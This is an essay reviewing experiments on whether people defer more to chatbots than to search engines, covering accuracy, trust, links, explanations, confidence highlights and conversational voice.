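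Whether people got the right answer depended largely on how they worded their queries. Most of the 23 people misled by a single query had pasted in the researchers' question, while the seven who got a right answer from one query had mostly rewritten it. The 11 who made four or more queries never received a wrong answer, presumably because they asked for the measurements separately. Nobody succeeded by catching the model's mistake, and no one who received a wrong answer went back to ask about a particular car or measurement. In a second experiment, colour-coded warnings on doubtful figures led more people to ask such follow-up questions.

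The model also seems to have encouraged the kind of question it answered badly. The researchers scored each query from 1 to 5 by counting the cars, measurements and calculations in it. Queries to the model averaged 3.4, compared with 1.8 for queries to the search engine. In Bing's records for 2022, fewer than 1% of searches for popular SUVs named two cars.

The rate of 27 out of 27 comes mostly from one mistake. The researchers had set the model to give identical replies to identical prompts, so many of the 27 probably read the same answer. The mistake was also unusually hard to spot, since it was a real measurement of the right car with the seats in the wrong position. It came after four rounds in which the model had mostly been right. The instructions limited people to one tool, so they could check the model only by asking it again.

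People who used the model rated their results as no less reliable than people who used the search engine did. Both groups mostly gave ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, which suggests that the people the model misled did not realise it. The model's users also enjoyed the task more, rating the experience at 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 among search engine users.

### The error that search users didn't meet

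The share of people who choose wrongly equals the share who see a wrong answer multiplied by the share of those who follow it, so the gap between 47% and 93% does not by itself measure the extra deference that a language model invites.

For the model, this gives 27/51 × 27/27, or about 53%. For the search engine, only the product is known, 7%. If search users believed every wrong figure they saw, about 7% of them saw one. If they believed only half of the wrong figures, about 14% did. Some may also have read a correct page and made an arithmetic mistake, in which case even fewer saw a wrong figure.

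The results are compatible with search users being just as deferential as model users. Bing often led them to pages that compared the two cars and had the right measurements. Someone who copied the numbers from the first such page without checking them would have scored as well as someone who checked three pages.

For a person buying a car in 2023, the search engine was the better tool for that question, whatever the reason people did worse with the chatbot. But the reason matters for predicting what happens when the tools change. A more accurate model would remove the problem if people did worse only because the model was wrong more often, but some of the problem would remain if a composed answer also makes people less wary.

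To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to put the seats-up figure in the search results as well, and there is no neutral way to do that. If they altered only one page, search users could have noticed that it disagreed with another, making the error easier to catch than the model's. If they altered every page, they would have removed the variety of sources, which is the main reason to expect search to protect people. Running both versions would show how much of any difference comes from seeing sources disagree and how much from the tool itself.

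### A false date and a list of politicians

In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), 48 Americans conversed with a copy of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 others used a copy of Google's search page for the same three tasks. The ChatGPT group finished in 11 minutes on average and the Google group in 19. Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 8.55 and 8.77 out of 10, but the results differed greatly between tasks.

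The first task was to find the name of the first woman in space and her age when she flew. Everyone with ChatGPT got full marks, while the Google group averaged 8.19. Google's top result was an article that contained the answer, but it mentioned several people, and some readers took the wrong name. Search users can get a false answer by misreading a correct page, a mistake they avoid when a tool states the answer directly.

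The third task was to check three statements from a news article. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.83 and the Google group 8.37. One statement gave the dates of the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen as 7 to 15 December, but the conference ended on the 18th. ChatGPT gave the correct dates when Xu and colleagues asked when the conference took place, but agreed with the wrong dates when they asked whether the statement was true.

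In the ChatGPT group, 70.8% marked the false dates as true, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. They don't give the matching figure for the Google group, but it can't have been more than 49%, because each statement was worth a third of the 10 points and the group lost an average of 1.63 points, about half a statement. The true share is probably lower, since people could also lose points on the other two statements.

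The share of people who accepted the false dates was at least 22 percentage points higher with ChatGPT than with Google. But ChatGPT's answers had often described the false dates as correct, while anyone who searched for the conference could easily find a page with the right ones. As with the cars, the two groups judged the same claim on different evidence.

Xu and colleagues also told participants to use no other tool and not to rely on their own knowledge, which is close to telling them to defer. Both groups had the same rule, but it restricted the chatbot users more, because they had nothing to check the chatbot against, while the Google users could still check what they found against the rest of the web.

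A similar rule affects the experiment with the widest gap. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 50 people in India and 64 students in Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQIA+ politicians had held various offices. In India 25 people used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, as did 34 of the students in Ireland, and the rest used Google.

| Country | Office | Correct with ChatGPT | Correct with Google |
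|---|---|---|---|
| India | State assembly | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| | National parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| | Village council | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland | County council | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| | National parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| | European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
| | Prime minister or deputy | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

Across all the questions, ChatGPT users in India were right 20% of the time and Google users 93%, while in Ireland the figures were 7% and 51%. On the question about state assemblies, 16 of ChatGPT's 22 wrong answers were that India had never elected such a member, and the other six were invented names.

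These scores reflect GPT-3.5's performance much more than deference, because the researchers told both groups to enter the answers they received into a form without changing them. A student who thought ChatGPT's answer was wrong would still have submitted it. For Irish county councils, ChatGPT named nobody and sensibly advised users to consult official websites and community organisations. The rules forbade them to do so during the task, and all 34 scored zero.

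The interviews that followed are better evidence, because the researchers asked people what they believed. Jacob and colleagues define the "Chat-Chamber" effect as a loop in which people accept a chatbot's false claims because the claims fit what they already think. One interviewee in India accepted a false claim that a politician was gay, citing his long hair and lack of a beard. Another, citing growing social acceptance, believed that India had four openly LGBTQIA+ members of parliament, when it had none. One interviewee did catch an error about a politician from their own state, and looked it up on Google.

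Nothing in these examples is peculiar to chatbots, since people also accept a news story or a friend's rumour more readily when it fits their view of the world. The interviews also show that authority need not be the only reason people accept a false answer, because some interviewees supplied supporting reasons themselves.

### Who checks the answers

Whether people check an answer is a more direct measure of deference than how many mistakes they make. In the interviews by Jacob and colleagues, 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had verified the information they received, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users.

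The difference is large, but checking was easier for the Google users. They could verify an answer during the task by opening a second link, and several said they had to because no single page settled the question. ChatGPT users had to wait until the task was over and then check with another tool. The interviewees were also volunteers. Still, some ChatGPT users gave reasons other than inconvenience for not checking. One said it was unnecessary because ChatGPT had done well on a college assignment, and another found its answers so full of data that they seemed to need no checking.

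The Google users didn't regard their extra checking as a benefit. One complained of getting "a bunch of choices" with no correct answer among them and thought ChatGPT would have saved an hour. Another was "a bit fatigued". A search engine can make people compare sources without making them more sceptical by temperament, because it leaves them to work out the answer themselves.

Diaries kept outside the laboratory also contain few checks. For *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants recorded what they looked up with either ChatGPT or Google. The 98 entries analysed from the ChatGPT group included only seven occasions on which someone checked whether the information was accurate. People don't write down every check, so the true number may be higher. Some may also have avoided asking ChatGPT risky questions, which would have left fewer answers to verify. One participant wrote that health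 was not something to trust a chatbot with.

When people have both tools, they sometimes use one to check the other. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave participants health questions and access to both a chatbot and a web search engine. People who switched from search to chat mostly wanted better or more relevant information, while those who switched from chat to search mostly wanted to verify what they had read. In many cases, though, participants accepted the chatbot's information without verifying it.

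People who had both a chatbot and a search engine were not noticeably more accurate than people who had only a search engine. They answered 61.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% in an earlier study by other researchers that used the same questions. The two studies had different participants, so the small gap isn't evidence that the chatbot did harm. The result does suggest that a second tool helps little if people seldom use it.

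Chatbot users may also put less thought into the task as a whole. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes an experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which 91 German university students researched a question with ChatGPT or Google and then wrote a recommendation. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort and gave weaker arguments. Less effort alone doesn't show more deference, since people can save effort on finding pages and still judge the answer carefully. But the weaker arguments suggest that these students didn't put the effort they saved into judging the answer.

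### Stated trust

If people defer more to chatbots because they trust them more, they should report more trust in chatbots than in search engines. The evidence for this is mixed. Spatharioti and colleagues found no difference in how reliable chatbot and search users thought their results were. Xu and colleagues found that people rated the quality of ChatGPT's information above Google's (5.90 compared with 4.62) but reported about the same trust in both tools.

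Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting the Search*, did find a difference in trust. They had 21 people each look up answers to six health questions, three with Google and three with ChatGPT, which ran a July 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the information at 4.05 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. They rated their trust in the tools themselves at 3.58 for ChatGPT and 3.31 for Google.

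Each of the 21 people used both tools, which makes a small difference easier to detect than when separate groups use one each. It also encourages people to compare the two as they fill in the form. Most participants were under 25, and many disliked the commercial content in Google's results, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance with Google more than faith in ChatGPT.

Higher trust did not make people keener to use ChatGPT for health questions. Their intention to use it averaged 3.52, compared with 3.57 for Google. One participant said they would follow online advice to drink water and stay in bed, but not advice to take a pill. Sun and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone followed a wrong answer, but remarks like this one suggest that whether people did so would depend on the advice.

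The interviews by Jacob and colleagues also point to higher trust in the chatbot. Google users were less certain of their information, while many ChatGPT users called ChatGPT reliable and convenient. However, this comparison is based on interviews with 23 people, not on ratings.

In the car experiment and the one by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, people who used the chatbot did worse on some questions but expressed about as much trust as those who used search. People can apparently accept a chatbot's mistakes without trusting it more than a search engine, perhaps because it gives them worse information.

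### What newer models change

All of the large gaps in accuracy come from experiments with GPT-3.5, which companies have since replaced with far more accurate models. An experiment with a newer model found almost no difference between chat and search, but it used questions to which neither tool could give a plainly wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, assigned 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before and afterwards, participants listed arguments on both sides and gave their own view. The chatbot group listed 2.77 new arguments on average and the search group 2.58. The two groups reasoned about equally well and trusted the information about equally, at 4.18 and 4.10 out of 5.

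The chatbot was also no better than the search engine at changing minds. About a third of each group shifted their opinion in some way, but only five chatbot users and three search users switched sides. This is weak evidence against deference, because a chatbot that sets out both sides of an old debate gives users little to defer to. A test of deference would need a chatbot that argued for one side, much as Epstein and Robertson ranked pages to favour one candidate.

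Yu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of moderate size, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also cite a much larger body of work by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from a language model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. Other people were also less likely to adopt the advice that the model's users then wrote. Someone with shallow knowledge of a subject is presumably less able to notice later wrong answers about it.

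In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the model saved people a lot of time, but in the debate experiment chatbot users took nearly eight minutes, compared with five and a half for search users. The difference in tasks may explain this. People looking for a single answer can stop once they have it, while people exploring a debate can keep reading for as long as the chatbot keeps producing text.

Another experiment found chat slower and also worse. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had residents of New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand concerts, plays and sports events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. One group used menus for date and type of event and a simple search box, a second used a chatbot, and a third used the same menus with a search box that used a language model. Participants then stated how much their chosen event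 was worth to them, in a bidding procedure that rewards honesty.

The group with only the chatbot spent 26% more time than the others and chose events they valued less. People who had both the menus and the chatbot valued their choices about 22% more than people with the chatbot alone. People with only the menus did about as well as those with both. The chatbot did worse only for people who were browsing without a particular artist, venue or team in mind. Without menus, people had to guess what was available, and they often asked for kinds of events that weren't in the catalogue.

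The way chat users chose events bears more directly on deference. Allu and Kagan found that they put their effort into writing queries, then often took one of the first suggestions without looking closely at the rest. College students did much the same with Google's top links nearly two decades earlier. Allu and Kagan's experiment was a fairer comparison than most because the same query would bring up the same events in every version, so the chatbot didn't have a worse set to offer. But it compared chat with menus, not with a web search engine, and choosing an event one likes less is different from accepting a wrong answer.

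People did no better when the researchers ran the chatbot on the much newer gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4 than when they ran it on gpt-4.1-mini, a cheaper model. A more capable model may not help when people struggle to know what to ask or to read the whole list.

Better models can make a large difference on questions of fact. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test run in July 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They tested six popular chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. They asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

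The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the question about the monastery. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-3.5 had accepted a wrong date for a climate conference because the question contained it. Complete failures were also less common with the chatbots than with the search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood without questioning it, and a chatbot's answer as a complete failure if it never challenged the falsehood.

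When errors are distributed this way, people who defer more to chatbots could still end up with fewer false beliefs. Suppose a search engine misleads on 20 questions in 100 and a chatbot on 10. The chatbot would leave people worse informed only if they accepted its errors more than twice as often as the search engine's, which is impossible if they already accept more than half of the search engine's errors. With GPT-3.5 and the Toyota, the chatbot had the higher error rate, so it would have misled people more often even if they had deferred to both tools equally.

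NPR tested the tools without any users, so its results can supply only error rates for this comparison. They may understate the search engines' error rates, because a search passed if any link on the first page was accurate, yet people tend to click near the top and might never open that link. Including Russia's Yandex among the four search engines may have raised the error rate for search on stories that Russia had spread. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links.

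The chatbots' answers had a similar weakness. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated the claim and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a successful debunking, but it wasn't a complete failure either, since whether it misled people would depend on how far they read.

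The summaries that language models now write at the top of search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. They still debunked the stories more often than not, though Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, so repeating the car experiment with Google's normal page would mean comparing one model's answer with another model's answer plus links.

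## Does a single synthesized answer raise deference?

Search engines first listed web pages that matched a query, then began recommending a single page, and later extracted an answer from it. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021) observed that users seem to prefer direct answers, but argued that these have more drawbacks for both users and developers than they might expect. Language models go further by composing an answer that may draw on many pages or on none, whereas an answer extracted from a page has an author.

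By late 2024, AI summaries were already common on Google. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries. Google returned a summary for 49% of the queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those meant to find a particular website. Summaries appeared for about half of the health queries and 5% of the shopping queries.

### What one answer leaves out

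Shah and Bender describe someone at risk of eviction who asks a search tool who can help. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. On a page of links, the person can see that there are several kinds of help and, from the names and web addresses, who offers each. A language model might blend text from several of these sites and link to one of them, which may not be the source of the advice. The person then can't tell how wide the choice was, or whether the advice came from a predatory company or the city government.

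Shah and Bender also expect an answer to seem more final than a pointer to another source. They borrow an example from other researchers, in which someone taking the painkiller OxyContin asks how many drinks they can have that night. A wrong reply that seems confident could do immediate harm if the person can't easily check its source.

A synthesized answer can also hide the fact that the sources contained no answer. Someone who opens five pages and finds nothing useful knows the search failed, but a language model given the same pages may still write a plausible reply. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) treats this problem as separate from bias and argues that a system that finds no answer should tell the user so and suggest how to continue.

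Ranked lists carry risks too. Shah and Bender complain that search engines let people who spread misinformation manipulate the results to appear beside credible sources. They also wouldn't be satisfied with a synthesized answer that included a note that opinions differ, because readers still wouldn't know how much support each opinion had or what kind of source it came from.

Many users of ranked lists never see the disagreement either. The students whose eye movements Pan and colleagues tracked strongly favoured the links near the top, and for someone who reads only the first page, a list of ten is in effect a single answer. Suppose that one page in ten is wrong about something, and that errors on different pages are unrelated. A person whose first page is wrong then has a 90% chance of finding a contradiction on the second. But if only a third of users open a second page, the share of misled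 users who find a contradiction is

1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3

and the other 70% are no better off than they would be with one answer. When pages copy from each other, the share is lower still. On the other hand, a results page prints short excerpts from several pages, so some people will notice two different dates without opening anything.

Putting an answer on the results page may narrow people's attention further. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) tracked people's eyes and found that people focused more on the top items in the list when the page included a direct answer. They also tested a page with several answers, which is closer to the comparison that matters here. However, eye movements are weak evidence of what people believe.

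### The same text with and without an AI label

In the spring of 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine queries, on topics ranging from gun control to vaccine schedules. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also asked how willing people were to share the answer with a friend.

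One group of 814 people saw the plain text and knew that AI had written it. Another 842 saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet, the box in which Google quotes a web page. Li and Aral told this second group that AI had not created the text. Four more groups knew that the text came from AI but received something extra. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those of the first group.

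| What people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| AI label, with links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| AI label, with doubtful claims highlighted | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| AI label, with the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| AI label, after a description of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

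Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the evidence on trust itself is thin. The difference is less than a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale, and it failed one of their own checks. When they randomly shuffled people's group labels 500 times, about 27% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The original test probably overstated the evidence because it treated nine ratings from one person much like ratings from nine different people. The difference in willingness to share held up better, so people seem to have been slightly more reluctant to share text that they believed a machine had written.

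Both groups in this experiment read the same block of text, without links, and neither saw a list of results. Li and Aral therefore tested a label and a layout, and their result can't show whether one answer invites more deference than ten results. It does count against the idea that people believe AI answers because of the AI label. Frequent AI users trusted the labelled text more than people who rarely or never used AI, so reluctance to trust it may fade as more people become regular users.

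Two of Google's nine answers were wrong. The one about fighting inflation recommended measures that governments use against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Inflation was also the only topic on which the AI label significantly lowered trust. With nine topics, that could easily be a coincidence, but it may mean that the label made people read more critically when there was an error to find.

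### Links that people don't open

Links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment whether or not they worked. For seven of the nine topics, the researchers prepared a second version of the answer with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the links group saw three of these altered answers. Trust was 0.021 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that could be due to chance. People given links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people without them. They spent the most time on the first page, but a bad link there made no detectable difference to their trust either.

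Li and Aral describe this as a "veneer of rigor". The description fits, but the test was weak. Only one link in an answer was bad, and the text of the answer didn't change, so a broken link gave people little reason to think that the claims were false. Links also raised trust by less than a tenth of a point. A randomly chosen figure for how many users had found such answers helpful had a larger effect. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

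In August 2024, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether links help people reject wrong answers, which trust ratings can't show (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. People could open the links but not search the web, and they were never told which answers were right.

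| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the 78.2% overstates deference, as the rate for Shaw and Nave's puzzles did. The comparison between formats is sounder because each participant saw every format and the researchers assigned formats to questions at random.

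In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one, although Li and Aral found that people trusted answers with links more. People with links were also more confident in their final answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even when Theta was wrong. But those links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of discovering that Theta was wrong, while Li and Aral's participants could only discover that a link was bad.

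Most people didn't look. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link accepted its answer 63% of the time. People who had links but left them closed accepted it 76% of the time, and people without links 80%. Since people opened links for only a quarter of the wrong answers that had them, the overall acceptance rate with links was

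0.25 × 63.0% + 0.75 × 75.8% ≈ 72.6%

or about 8 points lower than without links. Slightly more than half of that drop comes from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. The rest comes from cases in which the links stayed closed, and may be partly chance.

People who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had links but ignored them. They may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case the figures overstate how much the links helped. Even they accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. After opening a source, a reader must still find the relevant passage and be willing to believe it over the answer.

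### Fluent explanations

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, which could in principle help people spot mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Without links, acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and nearly 5 for wrong ones, so explanations did not simply make people more gullible. But people were still more willing to accept wrong answers when GPT-4o argued for them, as Kim and colleagues had prompted it to do.

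Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer without links, 28% of people wrote one when they had seen an explanation, compared with 65% when they had not. People were also more confident in their own answers when they had seen an explanation (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9). An explanation therefore seems to satisfy the curiosity that might have led someone to notice the mistake.

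Length alone may have some of this effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This doesn't show that longer explanations increase deference, because people can feel surer of an answer they would have accepted anyway.

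Some of Theta's explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put the population of Brazil at about 213 million and that of South America at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations had this kind of flaw, and people accepted 69.7% of the answers that came with them, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The flawed explanations came from just three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

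Readers can find such a contradiction without opening a link or a second page, if they read with some attention and, for Brazil, do a rough division. The check takes little effort, yet about seven in ten people still accepted the answer. People can use an explanation to find an error, but only if they treat it as evidence to test.

### Showing people where to check

People reading a list of links can notice a possible error when they see two different figures. A single answer removes that warning, but designers can add another. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in a second experiment on choosing cars, in which 120 people used the same language model. Language models produce text piece by piece and assign each piece a probability. For one group, the tool highlighted measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A second group saw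 only the red highlights, and a third saw none. The researchers used GPT-3, an older model than the one in their first experiment, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5.

On the first two choices, the model was mostly right and all three groups did well. On the third, its first reply often gave a wrong measurement, and 26% of people without highlights chose the better car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

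The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. In the group without them, 19 people asked the tool to make the whole comparison for both the second and the third choice. All 19 got a right answer on the second choice and a wrong one on the third, but only two followed up with a useful question on either occasion. In the two groups with highlights, 5 of the 24 people who asked for the whole comparison followed up on the second choice, when the model was mostly right. On the third choice, 15 of 31 did.

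People could check the tool without losing trust in it. The groups rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5 without highlights, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red only, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The experiment was unusually favourable to the highlights. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third choice, so a person who noticed the red figure and asked again would get the right number in green. Even with this help, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. Outside the laboratory, a model can be confidently wrong and may repeat the mistake when asked again.

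Asking the same chatbot again helped much less in a small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment. Sixteen people answered questions using ChatGPT (GPT-4o), then went through the same questions again with prompts such as asking for sources or claiming that the answer was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Follow-up questions can make people feel that they have checked an answer when the chatbot has mostly repeated it. Opening sources was more useful. In 7 of the 11 cases where someone got the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, they had checked a source.

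A warning seems to encourage checking when checking is easy. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting doubtful claims lowered trust, but people also spent five seconds less on each page. They had no search box and, in that group, no links, so the warning gave them a reason to rate the answer lower and move on. The participants choosing cars could act on the warning by running one more query.

People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she didn't need to. Others thought a percentage described how much of the answer was true, or how closely it followed its source. If a chatbot marks a false claim as certain, people who share the first view may check it less than if it had no mark.

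Warren and colleagues then tested several designs on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence ratings and source information slightly changed how people judged a response, but only until they learned whether it was right. That initial effect matters more, because chatbot users seldom learn straight away that an answer was wrong. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the design.

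### One answer, the explanation or the cost of checking

The best-supported explanation for deference is the effort of checking. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 6 to 10 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and in another experiment red highlights reduced wrong choices of car from 74% to about 45%. People still received a single composed answer in both cases, so if that alone were enough to make them defer, neither change should have helped. The highlights had the larger effect. They marked which figure to doubt, and people could check it with one query, whereas people given links had to decide whether to look and then find the passage themselves. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so comparing their effect sizes is only a rough guide.

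Explanations contribute less. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points without links and 9 with them. Some of this is probably also due to reduced checking, because people who had read an explanation were much less likely to want to ask another question. Removing explanations would be a poor remedy, since people would also reject more right answers. In Kim and colleagues' results, adding both an explanation and links left acceptance of wrong answers about the same but raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 13 points.

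No one has yet measured the effect of having one answer instead of several. In the first car experiment, whose tool could not converse, search users rarely saw the model's mistake. Li and Aral kept the mistake constant but showed everyone a single text. A better experiment would show the same false figure to one group by itself, to another beside a second answer that repeats it, and to a third beside one that contradicts it. If only the third group became warier, disagreement between the answers would matter more than their number. The results with red highlights make that outcome likely, because a contradiction, like a highlight, shows people which figure to doubt with no effort on their part.

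## Does a first-person, conversational voice raise deference?

Chatbots also talk differently from older tools. Most call themselves "I", reply to what the user has just typed and keep a friendly tone. Designers used to be warier of this. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues note in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) that Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant, Siri, advised against personal pronouns. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (2026), Ball argues that human-sounding output distorts how people judge AI.

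### Habits of conversation

People treated computers socially long before language models existed. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people automatically apply social rules to machines, for instance by being polite to them.

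Someone can be polite to a chatbot and still check everything it tells them. The argument that a conversational voice raises deference draws instead on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation expect each other to try to be truthful. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, suggest that people extend this expectation to chatbots and so find their answers more credible. But readers presumably expect encyclopedia writers to try to be truthful too, so for the argument to work, conversation would have to strengthen the expectation or make people less inclined to question it.

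A conversational voice might also lower deference. People tend to see machines as more objective than humans, as Dijkstra and colleagues found with expert systems, and a machine that sounds like a person might lose that advantage. The greater compliance with the supposed chatbot in Amiot and colleagues' wilderness quiz fits this.

### The word "I"

To test the pronoun by itself, Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated language model 20 preset questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Half of each group also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud.

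Using "I" made no overall difference to how accurate people thought the answers were, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. It also did not make the system seem more human or trustworthy.

Using "I" did change people's ratings on two topics, in opposite directions. With "I", they rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made its career information seem subjective. They could have explained the reverse result about as easily. They also cite the medication result in advising designers to consider alternatives to "I", but by the same reasoning the career result would favor keeping "I" if a designer wanted people to be warier of career advice.

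The test was weak because the pronoun appeared only once per answer, in a stock phrase that people had little reason to read after the first few questions. A real chatbot might write "I'd avoid that" or "I've checked, and you're right", which presents it as having opinions and having done some work. The results are evidence against the idea that the pronoun alone makes people more trusting, but they don't show what a fuller first-person style would do. The researchers also collected only ratings and did not plant errors to see whether people would accept them.

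In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, some of the same researchers (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later varied the same two features and analysed responses from 1,530 American adults in four generations. Again, "I" had no overall effect. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like than the others did, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health, while the youngest group was more likely to check answers about cooking. The researchers found no sign that the pronoun or the spoken voice affected one generation more than another, so the study does not support the worry that older people are especially susceptible to a human-sounding machine.

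### Typed and spoken answers

Speech had a clearer effect than the pronoun. In the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people who both read and heard the answers rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate, and the generational comparison had the same result. But speech did not make people rate the system as more trustworthy overall or less likely to say they would check the answers.

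Anderl and colleagues tested whether the way a tool delivers an answer affects how well people notice errors. In two experiments in 2023, they presented the same short texts to 1,222 people in Britain in one of three ways. Some people read what looked like a Wikipedia page, others watched a recording of ChatGPT typing the text in reply to a question, and the rest watched a video of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, speaking it. Half of the texts were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. People could catch some of these errors without knowing the subject, such as the advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it wouldn't notice them.

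People rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was. Discernment here means the gap between the ratings for accurate and inaccurate texts, since nobody had to accept or reject an answer. The table gives p-values, which show how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the formats had no effect.

| Discernment compared | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
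|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia | Worse with the voice assistant (p < 0.001) | Worse with the voice assistant (p = 0.008) |
| Chatbot and encyclopedia | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Worse with the chatbot (p = 0.029) |
| Voice assistant and chatbot | Worse with the voice assistant (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |

The voice assistant did worse than the encyclopedia in both experiments, but the chatbot did worse only in the second. Anderl and colleagues had predicted the chatbot's result before the second experiment, which makes a fluke less likely. They had also dropped two of the six topics, including the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people who got that text from the chatbot or the voice assistant had found the false version slightly more credible than the true one, so removing it should, if anything, have made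 the chatbot look better. Even so, one clear result out of two is modest support for the claim that typed conversation makes errors harder to notice.

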